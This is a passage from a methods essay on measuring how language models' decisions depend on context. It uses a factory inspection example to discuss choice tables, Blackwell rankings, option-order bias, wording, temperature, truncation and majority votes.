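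The experimenter also has to know the state. This is automatic in a simulation, but records contain mistakes. Suppose one in ten of the batches recorded as defective is really sound, and one in ten of those recorded as sound is really defective. The note's table changes from (0.80, 0.20) to (0.74, 0.26) and the log's from (0.70, 0.30) to (0.66, 0.34). The note still ranks above the log, because mislabelling multiplies both tables from the left by the same matrix $M$, and if $B = AG$ then $MB = (MA)G$. The ranking can change if the contexts draw on different records. If a quarter of the labels are wrong for batches with notes and none are wrong for batches with logs, the note's table becomes (0.65, 0.35) and the log ranks above it.

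Every prompt should state the base rate in the same words. Otherwise a context may suggest its own base rate. An inspector's visit, for example, could imply that somebody already suspected a fault. The stated rate doesn't have to match the share of defective batches in the experiment. It can be one in ten while the experimenter samples the two states equally, because each row of the table is estimated separately and the model carries nothing over from one prompt to the next.

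### Many texts for each state

The cheapest experiment uses one note about a defective batch and one about a sound batch, with a thousand draws from each. This measures whether the model tells two texts apart. With the three sorts of note from the first section, picking one note at random for each state leads to one of four results:

| Note on the defective batch | Note on the sound batch | Chance | Choice table | Against the log's (0.70, 0.30) |
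|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions cracks | Finds nothing wrong | 9/16 | (0.95, 0.15) | Note ranks above |
| Mentions cracks | Vague | 3/16 | (0.95, 0.35) | Note ranks above |
| Vague | Finds nothing wrong | 3/16 | (0.35, 0.15) | Log ranks above |
| Vague | Vague | 1/16 | (0.35, 0.35) | Log ranks above |

The true table, (0.80, 0.20), isn't among them. The experiment gets the ranking backwards one time in four, even if we know the log's table exactly, and extra draws only make the wrong answer look more certain.

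Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe the same problem in tests of model ability. They write the score on question $i$ as $\theta_i + s(x_i) + \epsilon_i$, where $\theta_i$ is what the tester wants to know, $s(x_i)$ is a systematic effect of the question's phrasing, and $\epsilon_i$ is random error. Averaging repeated draws reduces only $\epsilon_i$. The phrasing effect can at best average out over many natural phrasings, but most benchmarks phrase each question only one way, and the same few people write all the questions.

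The definition of a context therefore includes the population of texts. Notes written by inspectors at a real factory and a language model's imitations of those notes are different contexts. Jo and Wilson concede that generated phrasings can never match the natural distribution, which nobody knows.

### Leaks and the no-information control

Notes on defective batches tend to be longer because they list faults. If real inspectors write more about bad batches, length is part of the information in a note. But if a language model wrote the notes and was given the state, the extra length or a worried tone may be an artifact of how the notes were generated. The experiment's estimate would then include the effect of information that real notes don't contain.

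*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found such patterns in where models put the correct answer when they write multiple-choice questions. Llama models favoured A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favoured B, and Gemini models favoured B and C. Nearly all of them underused D. A careful experimenter gives the writer the inspector's findings but never the state, and uses a random number generator to choose batch numbers, dates and the order of the findings.

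One way to check for leaks is to rerun the experiment with the informative content removed and everything else unchanged. If nothing leaks, the two rows of the table should agree, so that $p = q$. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) offers a good model for removing the content. When it withholds a cost from a decision problem, it substitutes an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as one about how many minutes an intervention takes. In an inspector's note, a sentence about paperwork would replace each finding. The filler has to match each note separately, because giving every batch an identical blank note would make the rows agree even if the length of the original notes leaked the state.

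Only a difference between the rows indicates a leak. A model that rejects 70% of batches in both states leans towards REJECT, which is worth knowing but isn't a leak. Models also don't always report that they lack information. When Yamin and colleagues withheld costs from half of their problems and offered four descriptions of what was missing, small models that had to answer directly picked the right description only 11% to 43% of the time.

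*ABCD* (2026) extends the control to questions made of random words. Models still chose certain labels and positions more often than others, and they used patterns in the correct answers to the worked examples earlier in the prompt. Worked examples are therefore another possible leak, and the simplest remedy is to leave them out.

The control can only detect leaks in the text it keeps, so it would miss a worried tone in the findings, which it removes. A simple classifier that predicts the state from length, punctuation and word counts in the original notes can also detect leaks in the findings, but it can't distinguish an artefact from a habit of real inspectors.

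### The action set

Models sometimes choose none of the options they are offered. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, put 18 two-option dilemmas to nine models. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to choose on 74 of 720 draws when they called it directly, but never when they used Anthropic's command-line client. It often refused on the ground that a one-letter answer would distort a judgement that depends on the situation. The action set must include such answers, so the factory's has four members: REJECT, ACCEPT, REFUSE and UNCLEAR, where UNCLEAR covers every answer that doesn't fit the other three.

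It is tempting to merge the last two into one of the others. Merging is a garbling, so it can never add information and may remove some. Take two new contexts, D and E, and leave refusals aside:

| | REJECT | UNCLEAR | ACCEPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, defective | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| D, sound | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| E, defective | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| E, sound | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Merging UNCLEAR with ACCEPT multiplies each table by

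$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and both contexts become (0.60, 0.20). Before the merger D ranks above E. A clerk can turn D's answers into E's by forwarding every REJECT and tossing a coin between UNCLEAR and ACCEPT for the rest. With half the batches defective and a loss of 1 for either mistake, D is worth more to a manager, who loses 0.275 per batch with D and 0.30 with E. She does better with D because an UNCLEAR there points slightly towards a defect, and she scraps those batches.

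Refusals can do more damage, because recording them wrongly can reverse a ranking. Suppose that under the inspector's note the model refuses in half the cases where it would otherwise have rejected a defective batch, and never refuses on a sound one. Its probabilities on defective batches are then 0.40 for REJECT, 0.40 for REFUSE and 0.20 for ACCEPT. The note still ranks above the log, because anyone who reads REFUSE as REJECT recovers (0.80, 0.20). But an experimenter who records refusals as "not rejected" gets (0.40, 0.20), with ratios of 2 and 1.33, and wrongly concludes that the log ranks above the note.

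A long list of actions also makes the estimates less reliable, because it spreads the same draws over more columns. For example, an action with probability 1% in both states gives no information about the state. But with 200 draws per state, there is a 23% chance that it appears in only one state's draws. Its estimated likelihood ratio is then zero or infinite, and no context with finite ratios can rank above one whose table contains that action. A few categories that the experimenter fixes in advance are better than a dozen.

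Offering the model an "unclear" option may change its other choices, so it is not equivalent to recording an answer as UNCLEAR. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios, then added a third that was worse than both. The odds between the original two should have stayed the same. On an index where 1 means no change, the models' average scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B. In a single comparison, a score of 0.12 means that the odds changed by a factor of about 15. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that long menus also push choices towards the options at the top, even when the numbering is reversed. However, *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) calls the effect of the number of options less settled, partly because one earlier comparison changed the number of options and made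 the questions harder at the same time.

### Costs that change the best action

If the prompt leaves out what each mistake costs, the model has to supply costs of its own, and they may differ between contexts. A single pair of stated costs isn't enough either, since beliefs that never cross the threshold for action leave no trace in the choices. With $K$ and $L$ as before (the costs of scrapping a sound batch and of shipping a defective one), rejecting is the better choice when the probability of a defect exceeds

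$$\frac{K}{K+L}$$

Changing the costs moves this threshold.

Yamin and colleagues vary costs in this way. They turned rows from 20 public datasets into short case descriptions, ten per dataset, each about a possible event such as a machine failure or a student dropping out. The model chooses between ACT, which is right if the event happens, and HOLD. The cost of acting wrongly and the cost of holding wrongly come in five pairs, (10, 1), (10, 2), (1, 1), (2, 10) and (1, 10), which give thresholds of 0.909, 0.833, 0.5, 0.167 and 0.091. The prompts never include the threshold.

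Eight framings express the same trade-off. One is an insurance premium, one is a bet, and another is a choice between a flat fee and a larger payment that depends on the event. Only two use the words ACT and HOLD, and they give only the ratio of the two costs or of the two rewards for a correct decision, without amounts. Two hundred cases, five cost pairs, eight framings and two repetitions make 16,000 prompts for each way of asking. The model also estimated the probability of the event five times, in separate sessions that didn't mention actions or costs.

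The six models were small open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. When they had to answer without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Step-by-step reasoning cut this to between 5% and 8% for the three best models. The stakes also changed the stated probabilities, by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond sampling noise when the models answered directly. Fine-tuning reduced both errors, but its effect on decisions carried over less well to new framings than to new subjects. Yamin and colleagues note that earlier tests found frontier models fairly coherent, so these error sizes shouldn't be assumed to apply to them.

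If costs can move a model's beliefs as well as its threshold, a table at one pair of costs isn't comparable with a table at another. An experimenter should compare contexts at the same costs and in the same framing, then repeat the comparison at the next pair of costs. Widely spaced thresholds can also hide differences between contexts. If one kind of note leaves a 60% chance of a defect and another leaves a 75% chance, a reader who follows the costs perfectly treats them alike at all five of the study's thresholds, because none falls between 0.5 and 0.833.

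The study measures whether a model's actions follow from its own stated beliefs. It uses the recorded outcomes only to build and audit the cases. Sorting the cases by outcome would turn the data into choice tables, but each dataset has only ten cases, so there would be few for each state.

### Option order

The answer line in those prompts always lists the active option first, so a preference for the first option would look like a readiness to act. The size of this preference depends on the model and on how the question is asked. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on about 14,000 exam questions, placing the correct answer at A in all of them, then at B, C and D. When models answered directly, the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst position was 15.3 points for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and 3.6 points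 for GPT-5.2. When asked to reason step by step, all eight models had gaps between 1.5 and 5.1 points.

Li and colleagues conclude that scale greatly reduces the problem, but there are exceptions. The largest Qwen3 model had a gap of 12.1 points when answering directly, compared with 7.8 points for a model one-seventh its size. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points on questions in Chinese, even with reasoning.

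Position matters most when nothing else settles the choice. Buchanan and Foster offered twelve models two identical portfolios, labelled A and B. Seven models scored below 0.02 on an index that is 0 if the model always picks the same letter and 1 if both letters are equally likely. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.000. On ordinary classification items, however, *Maya a1* (2026) reports that the same Gemma model changed its answer at most 2.4% of the time when the options were rotated through every position. So in the factory, order should matter little after a note about cracks and a great deal after a vague note.

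The standard remedy is counterbalancing, which puts each option first in half of the prompts. Suppose that, without any effect of order, a model's odds of choosing REJECT would be 4 to 1 after any note on a defective batch and 1 to 4 after any note on a sound one, but that listing an option first multiplies its odds by four.

| Order of the options | $(p, q)$ | Ratio after REJECT | Ratio after ACCEPT |
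|---|---|---|---|
| REJECT first | (0.94, 0.50) | 1.9 | 8.5 |
| ACCEPT first | (0.50, 0.06) | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| Half of each | (0.72, 0.28) | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| No order effect | (0.80, 0.20) | 4 | 4 |

The Blackwell test cannot rank the table from either fixed order against the bottom row. If the note always ran with REJECT first and the log with ACCEPT first, the layout alone would stop the note from ranking above the log. Balancing the orders removes the tilt, but the balanced table is still a garbling of the table without an order effect.

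Buchanan and Foster avoid this loss by averaging log-odds instead of probabilities. For defective batches, the odds of REJECT are 16 when REJECT comes first and 1 when ACCEPT comes first. The average of ln 16 and ln 1 is ln 4, which recovers the 0.80. This works only if the advantage of coming first is the same in every prompt, and it fails when a model gives the same answer on every draw, because the log-odds are then infinite. It also estimates a different quantity from the average probability. If a manager's software shuffles the options and shows her only the verdict, her probabilities of seeing REJECT and ACCEPT for a defective batch are 0.72 and 0.28.

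With more than two options, a Latin square puts each option in each position equally often. *CCD-Bench* (2025) used one to order ten options in its tests of 17 models. The models still slightly favoured the first position, but every option appeared there in turn, so the bias helped all ten about equally.

Balancing the order of the options can hide the fact that a model is choosing by letter, regardless of what the options say. In one of the dilemmas that Won and colleagues used, Opus 4.8 answered B on all 20 draws with the options in one order and on all 20 with the options swapped. Its balanced frequency was 0.50, the same as for a model that compares the options and favors neither. Through the command-line client, Opus gave mostly the same letter in both orders on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on all 18. With reasoning enabled, each model did so on 4.

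Such a lock can reverse a ranking. If the model picks by position on two in five of the inspector's notes, in both states, and never on the sensor logs, the note's balanced table becomes 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.68 and 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.32, which ranks below the log's (0.70, 0.30). The check is to record the order of the options and count how often the majority answer for an instance stays in the same place when the options swap. Won and colleagues calculate that an indifferent model would do this on about a third of items by chance, so they treat the 9 of 18 they found for Claude Sonnet 5 as inconclusive.

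Researchers disagree about whether models favour a position or a label such as the letter A. *GYROval* (2026) reviews the dispute and concludes that permuting the options is the only workable remedy for hosted models that return text. The direction of the bias can also depend on the answer format. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), answers shifted 15.8 points towards the first option when the model restated its view freely and 23.3 points towards the last when it had to answer yes or no. Most of the larger effects in that paper came from GPT-5 mini. The order of the options therefore has to be balanced within each format and each context.

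### Wording

Older models could be extremely sensitive to the form of a prompt. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites differences of up to 76 accuracy points between templates for the same task. Recent studies of models' decisions have found much less sensitivity. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), 262 reworded prompts that had passed a check for equivalent meaning produced no reliable shift in the choices of four models. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found that rewording a patient's values changed fewer than 9% of three frontier models' clinical decisions on average. The study couldn't distinguish this from the 3% that changed when it repeated the same text. Reversing the patient's values changed the decisions sharply, so the test could detect a real difference.

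Other results give more reason to worry about wording. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), three equivalent wordings changed the scores by up to 13.3 points. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), answers to reworded questionnaire items correlated at 0.79 to 0.97 with the originals, but individual estimates could still change substantially. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), rewording produced a significant shift in 10% of comparisons, while changing the apparent setting in which the model was working produced one in 37%.

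A shift of a few points is harmless for many purposes, but a shift of one point was enough to stop the photograph from ranking above the log. It is therefore worth using several wordings, and the same ones in every context. Maia Polo and colleagues give a simple procedure for spreading a limited number of prompts evenly. Each step takes the wording with the fewest runs so far and pairs it with the least-used item that hasn't yet been run with that wording. Because pooling can destroy a ranking, the experimenter should keep the table for each wording as well as the average.

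### A specification for the factory

The basic prompt could read:

> You decide what happens to a batch of 200 machine parts. Half of all batches are defective. Shipping a defective batch costs 300. Scrapping a sound batch costs 100. Here is the inspector's note on this batch: [note]. Answer REJECT to scrap the batch or ACCEPT to ship it.

The rest of the design is as follows.

| Element | Choice |
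|---|---|
| States | Defective: 20 to 40 of the 200 parts have cracks. Sound: none do. |
| Batches | 200 simulated batches, 100 in each state |
| Contexts | A note and a sensor log for every batch. The writer of the note knows what ten randomly chosen parts looked like, and not the state. |
| Base rate | The same sentence in every prompt |
| Costs | $K/L$ of 1/9, 1/3, 1, 3 and 9, for thresholds of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 |
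| Options offered | REJECT and ACCEPT, each first in half of the prompts. The two cost sentences also swap places, independently of the options. |
| Answers recorded | REJECT, ACCEPT, REFUSE, UNCLEAR |
| Wordings | Four, in equal shares within each state and cost ratio. Two of them use SCRAP and SHIP, which count as REJECT and ACCEPT. |
| No-information control | Every note and log again at equal costs, with filler of the same length in place of each finding or reading |
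| Position check | 20 batches at equal costs, with 20 draws in each order |

One draw per batch, cost ratio and order gives 2,000 prompts per context, or 200 per state at each cost ratio. The control adds 400 prompts per context and the position check adds 800, for a total of 6,400 over the two contexts. The control is the weakest part of this design. With 200 answers per state, the difference between its two rows has a standard error of about 0.05 even if the answers are independent, so a leak that moves the probability of REJECT by five percentage points would usually go undetected.

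## How temperature changes the measured choices

The factory specification leaves out one setting that can reverse its result. Before turning a model's token scores into probabilities, the software divides them by the temperature $T$:

$$P_T(\text{next token is } i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the answer is a single token and only REJECT and ACCEPT have an appreciable probability. Then the sum cancels when we divide one probability by the other, which leaves

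$$\ln \frac{P_T(\text{REJECT})}{P_T(\text{ACCEPT})} = \frac{z_{\text{REJECT}} - z_{\text{ACCEPT}}}{T}$$

Temperature divides the log-odds by $T$. In the first section's example, REJECT's score was higher by 2.94, which gave it a probability of 0.95. At $T = 2$ the probability falls to 0.81, and at $T = 0.5$ it rises to 0.997. No temperature can move it across 0.5. As $T$ approaches zero, probabilities above 0.5 go to 1 and those below go to 0.

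### How a ranking reverses

Two new contexts, F and G, each have only one text per state. F is a customer's complaint and G is the weight of the batch.

| Temperature | F | G | Ratios for F | Ratios for G | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.95, 0.55) | (0.52, 0.48) | 1.73 and 9 | 1.08 and 1.08 | F above G |
| 0.1 | (1.00, 0.88) | (0.69, 0.31) | 1.13 and over 10¹¹ | 2.23 and 2.23 | None |
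| Towards 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 and undefined | Infinite | G above F |

At $T = 1$ the complaint informs the model's decisions far better than the weight does. But the model leans towards REJECT after both complaints, so a low temperature pushes both probabilities of REJECT to 1, and the manager can learn nothing from the answers. With either weight the model is almost undecided, but the two probabilities are on opposite sides of 50%, so at temperatures near zero the manager can identify the state from the answer every time. F ranks above G at any temperature above about 0.23.

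When $T$ is large, both ratios for a context are close to $1 + \Delta/(2T)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in log-odds between the two states at $T = 1$. This difference is 2.74 for F and 0.16 for G. At very high temperatures, the ratios therefore rank contexts by how much the state changes the model's log-odds, rather than by whether it changes the model's top choice, as they do at temperatures near zero.

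With more than one text per state, the formula applies to each text separately and not to the choice table. Here are the three sorts of inspector's note again, assuming one-token answers:

| Temperature | P(REJECT), cracks | P(REJECT), vague | P(REJECT), nothing wrong | Choice table | Ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.30 | (0.72, 0.33) | 2.2 and 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.15 | (0.80, 0.20) | 4 and 4 |
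| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.22 | 0.03 | (0.80, 0.08) | 10.2 and 4.7 |
| Towards 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (0.75, 0) | Infinite and 4 |

Applying the formula to the average (0.80, 0.20) would wrongly predict (0.94, 0.06) at $T = 0.5$ and (1, 0) near zero, so an experimenter who has kept only the choice table can't convert it to another temperature. An ACCEPT is stronger evidence of a sound batch at $T = 0.5$ than near zero, where the model accepts every defective batch that has a vague note, so the lowest temperature isn't the most informative.

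### What each setting measures

At $T = 1$ with no truncation, the software samples from the model's own probabilities, so the observed frequencies estimate them without bias. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports an experiment that used this setting for that reason. GPT-4o chose one of two brands of diapers or neither, 1,000 times at each of 16 prices. The experimenters also tried other temperatures at one of the prices. The leading brand's share was higher at temperatures below 1 than at $T = 1$, and the shares were more even at temperatures above 1.

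The model's own distribution over answers can differ from its confidence about the state. For example, a model that rejects a batch 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% sure that the batch is defective. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told models to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. When the two probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 31B picked the letter with the higher stated probability in all 23,040 of its immediate answers, at temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5.

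Sampling at a temperature near zero measures the model's top choice for each text. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) uses a temperature of 0 in its main experiments to recover the values models have learned for hotel features. This setting makes sense if we want to know what the model prefers but don't need to know how strongly.

The third option is to use the temperature set in the deployed software, because that setting produces the answers users get. If the factory calls the model at 0.3, the manager's losses depend on the choice table at 0.3. "The default" can mean different temperatures for different models. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), the baseline temperature was 1 for GPT, 0.7 for Qwen, 0.6 for Llama and 0.3 for DeepSeek. Sometimes the temperature can't be changed. Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini (2026) found in *Statistically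 Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* that gpt-5-mini's temperature is fixed at 1.

### Truncation

Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k truncation keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes top-p truncation as keeping the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Truncation makes some tokens impossible to sample, unlike temperature, which only changes how probable each token is.

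This matters because the Blackwell test uses ratios. Suppose one context has the table (0.88, 0.12) and another has (0.30, 0.05), again with one text per state and $T = 1$. Both ratios are 7.3 in the first context, while the second has ratios of 6 and 1.4, so the first ranks above the second. Now set top-p to 0.9. In the first context, no single answer reaches 0.9, so the software keeps both and the table stays the same. In the second context, ACCEPT has a probability of 0.95 on sound batches, so the software discards REJECT for those batches and the table becomes (0.30, 0). REJECT now occurs only on defective batches, so its ratio is infinite and the first context no longer ranks above the second.

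A low temperature can make this worse. If the software applies the temperature before it truncates, then at $T = 0.5$ the 0.88 becomes 0.98, and the first context loses its rarer answers as well. Top-k with a small $k$ mostly risks removing rare actions such as REFUSE, whose first token may rank low. Foster avoided both problems by running three open models on local hardware with top-p set to 1 and top-k turned off.

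### Majority votes

Some experimenters draw several answers to each prompt and record only the most common one. This changes the choice table in much the same way as lowering the temperature, though it may look like just a way to reduce noise. For a two-way choice near 50%, a vote over five draws at $T = 1$ is about as decisive as one draw at $T = 0.53$, and a vote over 101 draws is about as decisive as one at $T = 0.12$. With a majority vote over 101 answers to each text, context F becomes roughly (1.00, 0.84) and context G roughly (0.66, 0.34), so the ranking from single draws no longer holds.

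Voting over the draws is legitimate if the deployed system also votes. Otherwise, the experimenter should count every draw. Voting also can't correct mistakes that the draws share. Izzard and colleagues point out that repeated answers come from the same weights and training data, so agreement among them shows what the model tends to answer but doesn't show that the answer is right.

### When the model reasons first

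The formula for log-odds fails once the model writes anything before its verdict. Temperature then also changes which reasoning traces occur, and the final choice is a mixture over them:

$$P_T(a \mid x) = \sum_r P_T(r \mid x)\,P_T(a \mid x, r)$$

Here $r$ runs over the possible traces. Suppose that after a vague note the model starts by remarking either that the inspector checked few parts or that the note mentions no cracks. The first remark has a probability of 0.60 and leads to REJECT 55% of the time. The second leads to REJECT 5% of the time. Overall the model rejects 35% of these batches at $T = 1$, just as in the table of notes. If we treat each remark as a single token, we can work out what happens at other temperatures:

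| Temperature | P(few parts checked) | P(REJECT) after it | P(REJECT) after "no cracks" | P(REJECT) overall | One-token formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.003 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Towards 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At a temperature near zero, the model always makes the more likely remark and then gives the more likely verdict after it, which is REJECT. A majority vote at $T = 1$ would give ACCEPT, because 65% of the draws are ACCEPT. So with reasoning, a majority vote and a low temperature can give opposite answers. If the other notes keep their top verdicts, the near-zero choice table for the inspector's notes is (1, 0.25) with reasoning and (0.75, 0) without it. The Blackwell test ranks neither table above the other.

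Temperature never changes the order of single tokens by probability, but it can change the order of longer outputs because the software normalises the probabilities afresh at each token. In the example, the most likely output at $T = 1$ is the remark about cracks followed by ACCEPT, with a probability of 0.38. At $T = 0.5$ it is the remark about few parts followed by REJECT, with a probability of 0.41. This is a counterexample to a proposition in *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) that temperature never changes the order of a model's outputs by probability. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) cites studies in which temperature substantially altered the distribution of whole texts.

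Even a few words before the answer can affect the choice. In the diaper experiment, GPT-4o's choice appeared at about the sixth token on average. The brand was Pampers in 58% of the answers that named a brand right after "I would choose", and in 89% of those that began "I would choose to buy". These figures pool all 16 prices, so part of the gap may exist only because the wording varied with the price. But *From Model Choice to Model Belief* concludes more generally that temperature acts from the first token onwards and so affects everything that follows.

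In one case from Foster's data, the traces clearly differ in their arguments, so the randomness entered well before the last token. The game was matching pennies, in which one player (Row) wants to match the other's choice and the other player (Column) wants to avoid a match. Foster set Row's prize for matching on an action called Top to two, four or eight times the base prize. Gemma, playing Column with reasoning at $T = 1$, chose Left about 15% of the time when the multiple was eight. Foster read ten of its Column replies, five for each action, and in all ten Gemma correctly worked out how often an equilibrium player would choose Left. The five that chose Right noted that an equilibrium player would choose Right more often. The five that chose Left reasoned that both actions had the same payoff and picked the one with higher joint earnings.

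Reasoning changed the choices more than temperature did. With the eightfold prize, Qwen3.8 27B chose Top as Row in 65% of its immediate answers at $T = 1$ and in 99% of its answers with reasoning. Across the temperatures that Foster kept for immediate answers, the share ranged only from 65% to 77%. Apart from a small control at zero, Foster varied the temperature only for immediate answers, so these data don't show how the mixture over reasoning traces changes with temperature.

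### Experiments that vary the temperature

*Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) reports the experiment closest to a choice table. GPT-4o-mini had to say which of two boxes a ball came from, where the boxes held different proportions of red and blue balls. The state is the box, and Bayes' rule gives the correct probability of each box given the ball's colour. The experiment used 400 scenarios, with 20 draws each at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. The experimenters fitted a logistic curve to the share of answers naming the left box, as a function of its correct probability. The slope was effectively infinite at temperature 0, 13.25 at 0.5 and 8.93 at 1. According to the fitted curves, when the left box had a 60% chance of being right, the model would name it 71% of the time at $T = 1$, 79% at 0.5 and always at 0.

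The paper motivates this curve with an economic model called quantal response, in which people choose better options more often but not always. Its formula matches the temperature formula if the language model's scores are proportional to expected payoffs. Halving the temperature should then have doubled the slope to about 17.9, but the slope rose by only about half, so the proportionality is a rough approximation at best. Higher temperatures lowered performance with a single draw but raised it with votes of three or five draws, both on the boxes and on 500 maths questions. An experimenter who reports a vote therefore also needs to report the temperature of the draws.

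Foster's game shows how much the effect varies between models. Each of the 216 versions of the prompt got 40 valid one-letter answers at each temperature:

| Model | Temperature | Average share of the less common answer | Versions with at least 95% on one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.25 | 9.3% | 122 |
| | 1 | 28.9% | 7 |
| | 1.25 | 31.4% | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.25 | 1.5% | 201 |
| | 1 | 4.5% | 176 |
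| | 1.5 | 6.9% | 152 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 0.25 | 18.4% | 75 |
| | 1 | 36.1% | 0 |

Gemma's scores are usually so far apart that its answers at $T = 1$ are close to its answers near $T = 0$. For Qwen and Nemotron, sampling at these two temperatures measures quite different things.

These data also let us check the warning about averages. With the eightfold prize, Qwen chose Top 65.3% of the time at $T = 1$ and 76.7% at $T = 0.25$, pooled over all versions. Applying the formula to the pooled 65.3% predicts 93% at $T = 0.25$. Applying it separately to each of the 12 wordings at the middle base prize, and then averaging, predicts 80%. The second prediction is much closer to the observed 76.7%, even though it uses only 40 answers per wording and leaves out the other two base prizes.

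High temperatures also produce more answers that aren't in the action set. In the game, 15% of Qwen's answers at $T = 1.5$ were invalid, as were 10% of Nemotron's at 1.25 and 13% of Gemma's at 2. Some named a letter that wasn't on offer, and others ran until they hit the length limit. Foster dropped these temperatures and elsewhere replaced invalid answers with new draws. That works for studying valid choices, but a choice table should record invalid answers as UNCLEAR. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models*, degenerate text made it infeasible to collect data from Grok's reasoning models.

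Several other experiments found that temperature made little difference:

- *LLMs Contain Multitudes* reran an experiment on preferences between 15 countries with Llama 3.3 70B at five temperatures from 0 to 0.8. The rankings of the countries correlated at 0.976 or more, on average, with those at $T = 1$. Between 25 and 31 of 60 comparisons between settings were significant, compared with 22 at $T = 1$.
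- *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) ran a Mistral model at five temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. The format and length of its answers changed more than its ratings did.
- *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* varied temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and found no significant effect on an index of how consistent a model's choices are.
- *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* compared its results at 0 with ten runs at 0.7. The estimates were broadly similar, although their spread depended heavily on the model.

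These results are reassuring about averages, orderings and consistency scores, but less so about Blackwell rankings, which can depend on small probabilities that hardly affect an average. Studies that looked at the spread of answers did find an effect. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) simulated nine laboratory experiments in operations management and found that low temperatures often concentrated the answers on the most likely few, while higher temperatures widened the distribution. Helzner's *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) measured how steeply choice probabilities rise with expected utility. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each did two tasks, and temperature had a detectable effect in two of the four combinations of model and task.

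Small samples can also make temperature look more important than it is. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, asked gemini-3.1-flash-lite for the best album ever, 50 times at each of three temperatures. *The Dark Side of the Moon* got 90% of the answers at 0.8, 88% at 1.3 and 82% at 2.0. When the prompt described the user as American, *Abbey Road* led with 64% at 0.8, fell behind with 46% at 1.3 and led again with 58% at 2.0. Temperature can change which answer is most common when answers are several tokens long, as these were, so the reversal may be real. But the drop from 64% to 46% is less than two standard errors, so chance could also explain it.

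### One temperature or several

An experimenter usually wants to know about a single system, which is an argument for testing at a single temperature. A manager whose software samples at 1 has no use for the table at 0.1. Each additional temperature also requires another 6,400 draws in the factory design, and an experimenter who tries five temperatures has five chances to find a ranking by luck. The experimenter should therefore fix the temperature before collecting the data and use the same one for both contexts. Testing the complaint near zero and the weight at 1 would compare (1, 1) with (0.52, 0.48) and rank the weight first, although the complaint ranks above the weight when both are tested at 1.

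The reason to sweep the temperature is that a result measured at one temperature doesn't show whether it depends on that temperature. A reader could not tell from the tables for F and G at $T = 1$ that the ranking reverses near zero. If the claim is about the model in general, or if other people will deploy the model at settings they choose, the experimenter has to show at which temperatures the ranking holds. For one-token answers, token probabilities can replace some of the extra sampling.

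For the factory, a reasonable plan is to name one main setting in advance, either the deployed one or $T = 1$ without truncation, and base the claim on it. A second run near temperature zero then shows whether the ranking holds when only the top choices count. This run needs fewer draws, 2,440 per context instead of 3,200, because the position check takes about one draw in each order instead of 20. A few repeats are still worthwhile because *From Model Choice to Model Belief* reports that GPT-4o's token probabilities varied between identical requests even at temperature 0.

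## Reading token probabilities compared with counting sampled answers

A language model computes the probability of every possible next token before the software picks one. When the whole answer is a single token, an experimenter with access to these probabilities can read $P(a \mid x)$ directly instead of estimating it. One request with the inspector's vague note would return 0.35 for REJECT. Counting verdicts over 100 draws would give roughly the same value, with a standard error of 0.05. Some services return the probabilities as logarithms (logprobs), usually for only the few most likely tokens at each position.

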